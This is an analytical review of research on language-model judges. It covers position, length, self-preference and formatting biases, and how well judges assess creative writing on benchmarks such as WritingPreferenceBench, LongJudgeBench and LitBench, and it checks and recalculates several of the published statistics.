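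Answer order affects verdicts more when the items are hard. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.7% and 25.3%.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's tests of five judges, this raised every judge's agreement with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and lowered it on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik advises against swapping on tests like LLMBar, but the lower scores come largely from how the test counts ties. About 24% of the human labels in the MT-Bench sample were ties, while LLMBar has none, so every tie a judge records on LLMBar counts as a mistake. The judge loses the points it would win by luck in a single order, as it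 does under JudgeBench's two-order rule. Giving half a point for each tie would roughly restore them.

The best results on MT-Bench mostly came from combining the swap with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a score on each of five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. The combination made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015.

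### Length

Published findings on length seem to contradict each other, mainly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | Responses compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Existing MT-Bench answers | Correlation between difference in length and verdict | About 0.010 or less for all 21 judges |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Answers from five models | How much more often judges choose the longer answer than people do | 4.7 points more on average |
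| Soumik | An answer and a version rewritten to be longer without new facts | Score from −1 (shorter) to 1 (longer) | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A better answer made shorter and a worse one made longer | Correct verdicts that become wrong | 11% to 74% |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length has become much less of a practical problem, though they warn against extending this to other rubrics or tasks. Their measure does not separate length from content. Longer answers are often better, and people in PRIMEAPE preferred the longer one about 60% of the time, so a judge that agreed with people should usually show some positive correlation with length. The reported values are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. One possible cause is that the calculation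 reversed the sign of the length difference when the answers were swapped, but not the verdict, so the two orders cancelled out. Whatever the cause, the near-zero figures are weak evidence that judges ignore length.

Longer answers may be better, so Mikhailov and colleagues use people's choices as the baseline. On overall quality, judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. An answer twice as long usually says more, so judges may be rewarding extra content that people did not value. Mikhailov and colleagues say their data do not isolate the effect of length.

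The judge's tendency to pick a winner rather than call a tie explains part of the difference. When a person called a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This probably explains the 6.2-point length effect even on safety, where people saw a difference in only about one pair in twenty.

The length effect is largest on naturalness, at 6.5 points, but this average combines opposite results. In English, people chose the longer answer as more natural about half the time, and judges did so 14.4 points more often. In Hindi, people chose it 84% of the time, and judges did so 8.3 points less often. A judge that prefers longer answers can therefore look unbiased, or biased towards short ones, if the people it is compared with prefer longer answers as strongly or more strongly.

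Soumik's experiment comes closer to isolating length. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer text, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) did not. All five judges chose a complete answer over one cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases, so they can detect when extra length is useful.

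One of the study's main claims is still that judges in general prefer concise answers, which conflicts with its own corrected figures. The original calculation assumed that the expanded answer was always longer, but it was shorter in 16 of the 50 pairs. Even Claude's −0.12 is not clear evidence of a preference for concise answers, because the margin of error with 50 pairs can be as large as ±0.28. The scores also depend on the prompt. With the combined prompt and order swap that worked best on MT-Bench, Claude's score rose to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28, so a change that improves agreement with people can increase a judge's preference for length.

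Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length can override quality. One model shortened the better answer in each pair and lengthened the worse one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the better answer was still better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then changed 11.2% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini changed 30.5%, and Auto-J-13B, a model trained as a judge, changed 73.8%. The check removed 209 of the original 500 pairs. Length may also have misled Gemini into rejecting some valid pairs, in which case the test understates the problem.

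Evaluators can also correct for length after the judging. Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the chatbot test AlpacaEval, estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. If a chatbot wins 58% of comparisons overall but only 50% of those in which both answers have similar lengths, its corrected win rate would be close to 50%. This is fair if the extra words are padding, but if the answers are longer because they cover more, the correction removes some of a real advantage.

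### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to test by experiment because researchers cannot change who wrote a text and leave everything else the same. A judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better. To account for this, Mikhailov and colleagues calculate how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtract the same figure for six judges from unrelated families. If the judge prefers those answers 10 points more often than people do, and the unrelated judges prefer them 4 points more often, self-preference is 6 points.

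Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. It doesn't simply follow the family name, however. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The biases also vary by criterion:

| PRIMEAPE criterion | Position score | Preference for the longer answer, judges minus people | Self-preference |
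|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.20 | +1.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Naturalness | +0.06 | +6.5 points | +5.3 points |
| Truthfulness | +0.14 | +6.2 points | +4.4 points |
| Safety | +0.17 | +6.2 points | +1.7 points |
| Overall quality | +0.12 | +3.2 points | +5.7 points |

(The self-preference figures for relevance and truthfulness are averages calculated from the published results for the twelve combinations.)

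Self-preference is strongest on overall quality and naturalness, which Mikhailov and colleagues consider the most subjective criteria. They cite similar results from rubric-based grading, where self-preference is stronger for communication tone than for instruction following. Using a judge from the same family as one of the models being compared is therefore riskier when judging the tone of their emails than when checking whether the emails give a reason.

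Several proposed remedies rely on groups of judges. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) uses several models together to reduce each one's preference for its own answers, and *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) adjusts judges to reduce disagreement between them. Neither method needs human labels, which makes them less expensive, but agreement between judges is a poor guide when they make the same mistakes, as the best judges in PRIMEAPE often did. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when judges debated a case, biases grew sharply after the first round and stayed high. They grew less when a separate model, a meta-judge, assessed the judges' verdicts.

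### Presentation style

RM-Bench tests whether presentation can outweigh correctness by pairing each version of a right response (short, detailed, or formatted in Markdown with headings, lists and bold type) with each version of a wrong one:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | Same style | Style favours wrong | Style favours wrong |
| **Right, detailed** | Style favours right | Same style | Style favours wrong |
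| **Right, Markdown** | Style favours right | Style favours right | Same style |

A judge that always chose the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would get the three lower-left cells right, the three upper-right cells wrong and half of the diagonal right. Its average would be 50%, the same as if it had guessed every time. An evaluator therefore needs separate scores for the three groups. A large gap between the lower-left and upper-right scores shows that presentation is influencing the verdicts, but the gap can overstate the bias if the short version leaves out something useful, which Land and Bikel suspected was true of many chat items.

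Soumik tested formatting separately, with 50 pairs that had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders. A score of +1 would mean the judge always chose Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose Markdown 88% of the time.

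This preference may not be a bias, since lists and headings can make an answer easier to read. *Auditing the Judge* criticises earlier work on bias for not basing its lists of biases on what people prefer. Soumik did make a small comparison with people. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so people seem to have no consistent preference.

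The preference also depends on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose Markdown. On creative writing, Claude had no preference (0.00), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a weak preference for Markdown (+0.25) and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only 20 judgments, but they suggest that the formatting bias mainly affects technical answers. The experiment did not test differences such as formal versus casual wording, so it doesn't show whether a judge would favour Sam's warm email over the curt one.

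Removing formatting before judging is the surest remedy when formatting is irrelevant. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The remaining bias could still decide a close contest between two chatbots. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judges' preferences reflect progress on more concrete measures.

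Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested LLM judges of code for bias by changing features that do not affect whether a program works, such as variable names, comments and formatting. The changes raised some scores and lowered others for every judge they tested, even when the judge wrote test cases before scoring.

### Persuasive writing about research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that score research ideas. A model can produce ideas far faster than anyone can test them, so a judge's scores may decide which ones get time and money. Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and used 15 versions of each. Some changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful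 detail, and a few combined both kinds of change.

Three measures summarise the results. The Style Bias Index is meant to show how far scores move when only the style changes, with a simple paraphrase as the control. If J is the judge's score, the index is the average of

|(J_style − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain)|

J_plain cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. Because the index ignores the direction of the gap, it also counts random variation in the scores. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the idea with more substance gets the higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a plainly written strong idea beats a persuasively written weak one.

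Ji and colleagues stress that a low bias index is not enough. A judge that gave every idea 7 out of 10 would have a perfect index of 0 but would also score 0 on the other two measures, because no idea would beat another.

Without help, judges had a bias index of 0.566, recognised the stronger substance 50.4% of the time and preferred the strong idea to the persuasive weak one 55.4% of the time. Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to describe an idea's style and warn the judge not to reward it, leaving the judge itself unchanged. The two success rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, but the bias index fell only to 0.501, so the warnings did much more to help judges recognise substance than to make their scores more consistent. The separate model may also have learned to recognise the benchmark's own kinds of rewriting, in which case it would help less with ideas from elsewhere.

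### Twelve biases and a training remedy

The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built, JudgeBiasBench, covers more kinds of bias than the other experiments:

| Group | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the response | Length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, agreement with the user, emotional tone, concrete-looking detail |
| Context | A claim that most people prefer the worse response, or a "wait, let me think" remark between the two |
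| Presentation | Order of the responses |
| Identity | A statement of the writer's gender or race |

To test surface features, a model removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. Averaged over the twelve types of bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10.2% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 11.8% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 35.2%. Attractive formatting had the largest effect on Claude, changing 22.1% of its correct verdicts, compared with 5.9% for assertiveness and 5.5% for emotional tone.

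The identity results are less clear. When the researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better response, o4-mini changed 18.9% of its verdicts for statements of gender and 25.5% for statements of race. The judge might have been reacting to the identity itself, or to a response that opened with an irrelevant personal remark. Testing an equally irrelevant remark about something else would help to separate the two explanations.

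Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist these biases. They used GPT-4o to write extra responses that had the biasing feature but contained errors, and rewarded judges for still preferring the correct response. They trained reward models to score the correct response above all the flawed ones.

| Judge | Correct verdicts changed | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as a generative judge, ordinary training | 20.7% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
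| The same, bias-aware training | 10.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a reward model, ordinary training | 33.3% | 60.9% | 69.8% |
| The same, bias-aware training | 12.2% | 58.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model, ordinary training | 31.2% | 60.6% | 67.3% |
| The same, bias-aware training | 9.3% | 56.6% | 70.1% |

The training more than halved the bias of both reward models and nearly halved that of the generative judge. All three lost 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. On RM-Bench, the reward models improved and the generative judge got slightly worse. When the generative judge trained on equal numbers of bias examples and ordinary pairs, instead of one bias example for every four ordinary pairs, its bias was no lower and its RewardBench score fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

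### Ignoring style and grading style

A judge that learns to ignore style might become worse at grading it, but none of these experiments measures how well the same judge does both. Zhou and colleagues tested their trained judges on general benchmarks covering areas such as chat, reasoning and safety, and Ji and colleagues treated style as a distraction in all three of their measures.

However, the bias-aware training may have done more than teach judges to ignore surface features. The trained Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the pairs with an added bias. If it had only learned to ignore the added features, the two figures should have been about equal. In both the training examples and the test, surface features such as assertiveness or emotional tone mark the worse response, so the model may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. Filtering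 the test pairs could also explain some of the difference, by removing those in which the added feature made the better response harder to recognise. If the model did learn to penalise emotional tone, it might mark down Sam's warm email even when Sam had asked for warmth.

The risk probably depends on how the bias is corrected. An evaluator can delete an instruction to ignore style, or switch off a helper model like the one Ji and colleagues trained, without changing the judge. Training, however, does change the judge. A generative judge may still be able to follow a new instruction to grade style afterward, but a scalar reward model cannot.

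A direct test would ask the same judge two questions about the same emails, before and after the training. The first would be "Which email explains why Sam can't come?", with one email that gives the reason and one that doesn't, each in a warm and a curt version. The verdict should stay the same whichever versions the judge sees. The second would be "Which email sounds more like Sam?", with some of Sam's old emails in the prompt and two drafts that both give the reason, so the verdict should depend on style. If training improved the first result and left the second unchanged, the judge would have learned when to ignore style. If the second result fell towards 50%, the training would have removed an ability that the evaluator may need.

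## Preferences between competent pieces of writing

A judge that has learned to ignore style may be no use for deciding which of two correct texts is better written. WritingPreferenceBench is the most direct test of this ability. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The pairs cover 51 categories, from fantasy stories and poems to cover letters and slogans. A first version appeared in October 2025 and a revision in January 2026.

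### Building pairs without errors

Two creative writing teachers drafted a short brief for each category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full prompts, which the teachers revised. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that is now used as a cupboard and still has an old shopping list on its door. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic check discarded about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

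Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3. They gave a 3 to texts that were creative and fit to publish, a 2 to competent but predictable ones, a 1 to formulaic ones, and a 0 to those that were fundamentally flawed or off topic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly. Ying and colleagues argue that the remaining differences between the texts are in creativity, style and emotional effect.

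The two-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds. If three people must each choose one of two texts, at least two will always agree, even if they choose at random. These raters could also give both texts the same score, so the rule excludes some pairs, and requiring a one-point gap excludes more. Neither condition shows that a fourth reader would make the same choice.

Many of the losing texts also seem to be less than competent. Rejected English texts have a mean score of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.55, and rejected Chinese texts have a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.57. If scores are whole numbers, a rejected text can score 2 at most, and these figures determine how many texts received each score:

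| Rejected texts | Scored 2 (competent) | Scored 1 (formulaic) | Scored 0 (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| Chinese | 22% | 67% | 11% |

Most English pairs compare two competent texts, but most Chinese pairs compare a good text with one that raters found formulaic or worse. That should make the Chinese pairs easier to judge.

Length is not fully matched either. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians (962 and 792) are closer. A judge that simply favoured longer texts might therefore score above 50%.

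### What the averages hide

Ying and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 53.9% for 14 prompted judges and 52.7% for four scalar reward models, and call both indistinguishable from guessing. The individual results vary much more:

| Model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | Prompted judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
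| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3-high | Prompted judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B | Prompted judge | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |

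Although the mean is near 50%, nine of the 14 judges score above chance on the 1,200 English pairs by more than the margin of error, which is about 3 percentage points either way. Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well above chance in both languages.

On 600 Chinese pairs, o3-high agreed with the raters 42.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A judge with no preference between the texts would score near 50%. Unless unreadable answers counted as mistakes, o3-high must have fairly consistently preferred the texts that the raters marked down.

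*Beyond Correctness* tests three generative reward models, which reason before they choose, and their mean score across both languages is 64.6%. The paper's claim that such models reach 81.8% is based on one model's score in one language. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model that writes no reasoning, matched the 14-billion-parameter generative model in English. The finding that reward models beat prompted judges also depends on one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other six reward models average 54.5%.

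Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing well may require written reasoning, but find that reasoning gives prompted judges no advantage. That comparison is hard to interpret because they count DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, as standard models.

One of the published rows is probably a copying error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one nearly four times as large, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Leaving out both rows raises the mean for scalar models from 52.7% to 54.7%. The likely error also weakens the claim, at least for English, that the 27-billion-parameter model does no better than smaller ones.

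A single model's scores can differ by more than 40 points between genres, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign of brittle, genre-specific rules. These differences seem to rest on very few pairs. AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry fits 2 correct out of 11, and nearly every other score in that column is also a multiple of one eleventh. The 95% interval for 2 out of 11 runs from about 2% to 52%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The lowest score on English scriptwriting, 17.4%, fits 4 out of 23, with an interval of about 5% to 39%. *Beyond Correctness* reports at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and the benchmark has 600.

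Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the English scriptwriting pairs, and their average was 32%. The judges all read the same 23 pairs, so their results are not 14 independent tests, but they suggest that the judges liked similar scripts and that the raters preferred others.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues included 263 of these pairs in LongJudgeBench and ran newer judges on them in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. They also counted how often swapping the two texts reversed the verdict, which distinguishes unstable judges from stable ones that disagree with the raters.

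A reversed verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it adds half a point to the average. If f is the share of pairs that reverse and c is accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) × c

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.584 = 0.31 + 0.38c, so c = 0.72. The last two columns below use this formula and assume the judges gave no ties or unusable answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts that reverse | Right in both orders | Accuracy on steady verdicts |
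|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 54% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 37% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 27% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 12% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 have similar accuracy for nearly opposite reasons. DeepSeek's verdict usually depended on the order of the two pieces, but in the 100 or so pairs where it didn't, DeepSeek agreed with the raters 72% of the time. Kimi's verdict almost never depended on the order, but it matched the raters' only slightly more often than chance. Running both orders and discarding reversed verdicts would help an evaluator who uses DeepSeek, but would discard most of the comparisons. It would help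 little with Kimi, because few of its verdicts reverse.

With 263 pairs, the margin of error is up to 6 points, so the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini are indistinguishable from chance, while Qwen3-32B's is clearly above it. General ability does not predict the ranking, since Qwen3-32B beat both the larger Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Stronger models released since GPT-5.2, which dates from late 2025, may do better.

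### Rubrics on creative writing and on research reports

LongJudgeBench also covers other long texts, so it can show whether aids that help judges on those texts also help them on creative writing. Chen and colleagues tested each judge with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference text, and with both the rubric and the reference text. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges, calculated from the published results.

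| Task | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports with tables and layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Checking a final answer | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
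| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |

On creative writing, the rubric helped only GPT-5.2, whose score rose from 52.7% to 57.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score stayed the same, and the other six models' scores fell slightly. On the plain-text research reports, the rubric raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71.

One likely reason for the difference is that rubrics can specify some qualities more precisely than others. Experts graded the reports on coverage, insight, instruction following and readability, and a judge told that coverage counts can look for missing topics. But telling a judge to reward creativity and emotional effect doesn't determine which of two poems has more of them.

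Part of the gain on reports may also come from fewer ties. A judge scores each report separately, and a comparison counts as wrong if the judge gives both reports the same score when the experts did not. With the rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%, but Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, rose only from 0.23 to 0.28. The rubric probably did more to make the scores finely graded than to improve the judge's ability to identify the better report.

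No form of help worked in every case. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.4% across the tasks that had one, and adding a rubric lowered its average to 62.5%. Chen and colleagues also counted it as an error when a prompt was too long for the model or the model refused to answer, so some errors did not reflect poor judgment.

In other cases, a polished text misled the judge. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field in chemistry software when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but dealt with the uncertain orientation in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Qwen3-Max gave 8.85 to another report, which had a human score of 5.37 because it confused two ways of streaming data. An expert can point to what is missing or wrong in these reports, but can rarely do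 that with a poem that is merely dull.

### Stories that Reddit readers voted for

Judges look better on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which uses readers' votes instead of trained raters. It takes 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Each story had at least ten upvotes. The winner needed a clear lead and had to have been posted later, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. At first, 65% of the winners were the longer story, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

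Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored 70% to 71%, and smaller open models scored 58% to 66%. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Training the generative reward model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, which is further evidence that judging writing doesn't require written reasoning.

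The prompts explain part of the difference from WritingPreferenceBench. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the judges and kept the most accurate one for each model family. Three of the six have the judge predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit instead of choosing the better story. A judge can predict that Reddit readers will like a twist ending even if it wouldn't rate the story higher for having one, and predicting the preferences of a known audience is probably easier than applying an unstated standard of quality.

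Whether people or language models wrote the stories may matter even more. LitBench's stories come from many different people, whereas every text in WritingPreferenceBench comes from a language model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 of the prompts, in batches of 64. Their reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 online workers compared them. The workers chose the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on human-written stories, did no better than chance. With only 40 pairs the exact figures are uncertain, but both judges did much worse on model-written stories, even though the reward model had selected pairs it rated far apart in quality. Evaluators who compare chatbots usually face this harder task of judging model-written text.

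Upvotes are an imperfect measure of taste because few readers compare two stories directly and people may vote for social reasons. Fein and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. A judge that scores 73% on LitBench can therefore predict, to some extent, what that group likes.

Newer reward models have not moved far beyond these figures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested several in October 2026 on LitBench and on WQ-Arena, a set of writing comparisons with votes from the website LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena):

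| Model | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-14B, a generative reward model | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| UltraRM-13B, a scalar reward model from 2023 | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, prompted without further training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, trained on people's choices | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, trained on choices and critiques | 69.6% | 65.2% |

RM-R1-14B does no better here than an ordinary model with a prompt, although another model in its family scored 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench. The family's approach does not seem to give a general advantage in judging writing.

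The last row comes from a method that also teaches the judge why people preferred a text. About a fifth of the training pairs came with critiques written by people. A helper model turns these into a list of points that a good critique should mention, learns to write such lists for the other pairs, and scores the judge's own critiques by

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the judge covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earns this bonus only if it also picks the right text. The critiques added about three points of accuracy on both benchmarks. LitBench's older pairs were part of the training data, so the gain on WQ-Arena is the better evidence.

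### Poor taste or little agreement

LLM judges may score low on writing because they are bad at recognizing better writing, or because the reference verdicts reflect the preferences of a few raters that other readers would not share.

The simple model that gave MT-Bench's limit also shows how much the second explanation could account for. If each reader independently picks the more popular text with probability a, a majority of three raters picks it with probability

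a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

Even a judge that always chose the piece most readers prefer could match the raters at most 65% of the time if readers split 60 to 40, 78% if they split 70 to 30, and 90% if they split 80 to 20. WritingPreferenceBench's rule about score gaps should raise this limit by removing close pairs. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 66% in English could be close to the best possible score or far below it, depending on how readers split on the remaining pairs, which can't be measured without more raters.

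Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, argue that users share little taste. They studied 10,794 choices by LMArena users on creative and everyday requests that needed no technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them, although the researchers had already removed pairs that users marked as both bad. Seven reward models differed widely in how well they recognised correct answers, scoring from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2, but they all agreed with the users 60% to 69% of the time.

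Jia and colleagues infer that tastes split roughly 70 to 30. The results fit that view but do not establish it, because seven models trained on similar data could all miss the same shared preference. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to guess why someone might prefer each answer. The reasons for chosen and rejected answers did not form separate groups. Some users liked detail and others liked brevity. But sorting the reasons automatically into two groups is a crude test that could easily miss a modest shared preference.

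One result suggests that the verdicts in WritingPreferenceBench are not mostly arbitrary. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B matched 81.8% of the English verdicts, which no model could do if readers usually split 60 to 40 and the raters were a random sample of them. Under the simple model, that score requires a split of at least 73 to 27. Some of RM-R1's accuracy may come from length, since the preferred English texts tend to be longer, and scoring a rule that always picks the longer text would show how much.

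Poor taste is a good description of GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts mostly depended on the order of the texts, but Kimi K2.6 and o3-high seem to have steady preferences that differ from the raters'. The judges' overlapping errors in PRIMEAPE suggest that other models may share these preferences.

A second panel of raters could settle much of this. If three new raters reproduced 90% of the verdicts, a judge that matched only 55% would clearly be missing something that readers see. If the new raters reproduced only 60%, the same judge would be doing nearly as well as they did, and the benchmark could not show which of two good judges was better.

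### Stating a preference or supplying an example

An evaluator who knows what readers want can tell the judge, rather than rely on the judge's own preferences. Jia and colleagues gave judges the reasons that GPT-4o had suggested for preferring one answer, then asked which answer fitted them. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 95% of the time when the reasons supported the user's real choice, and 88% to 89% of the time when they supported the other answer. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from about 62% without reasons to 86% with them.

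The task was easier than it sounds, because GPT-4o had read both answers before writing the reasons. A reason such as "prefers a step-by-step structure" may describe the one visible difference between the answers. The results show that judges can apply a stated preference, not that they can discover what a user wants. Judges also applied a preference less reliably when it went against the popular choice, so a judge told to prefer curt emails might still sometimes pick Sam's warm one.

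The choice of preference can change a whole ranking. Jia and colleagues built DailyBench, a set of 522 everyday requests, and ranked 12 chatbots on it with a reward model that follows stated criteria. When the criterion was detailed analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. When it was concise, readable answers, the two swapped places. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.83, so a single ranking by "writing quality" would have hidden how much the order depended on the preferred length.

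An example of good writing can help where a list of qualities does not. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of essays, stories, speeches and other genres. It scored each text from 1 to 10 beside a reference, usually by a professional writer, that counted as a 6. The researchers then checked whether the judge ranked pairs of texts in the same order as expert raters, and repeated the test with one part of the prompt missing:

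| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Editing a draft | Writing from a short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the scoring rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the list of qualities | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

The reference mattered most on every task. Without it, agreement on texts written from a short instruction fell from 92% to 56%, which is close to GPT-5.2's result on creative writing in LongJudgeBench.

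These figures probably overstate how well such a judge would work elsewhere. The texts came from models as different as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.2, so many pairs must have had an obvious winner. The percentages are consistent with 50 pairs per task, which would give the 56% a margin of error of about 14 points. In the gap-filling task, the human raters' instructions also included the judge's reference text as an example of a text worth 4 out of 5, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from that shared standard.

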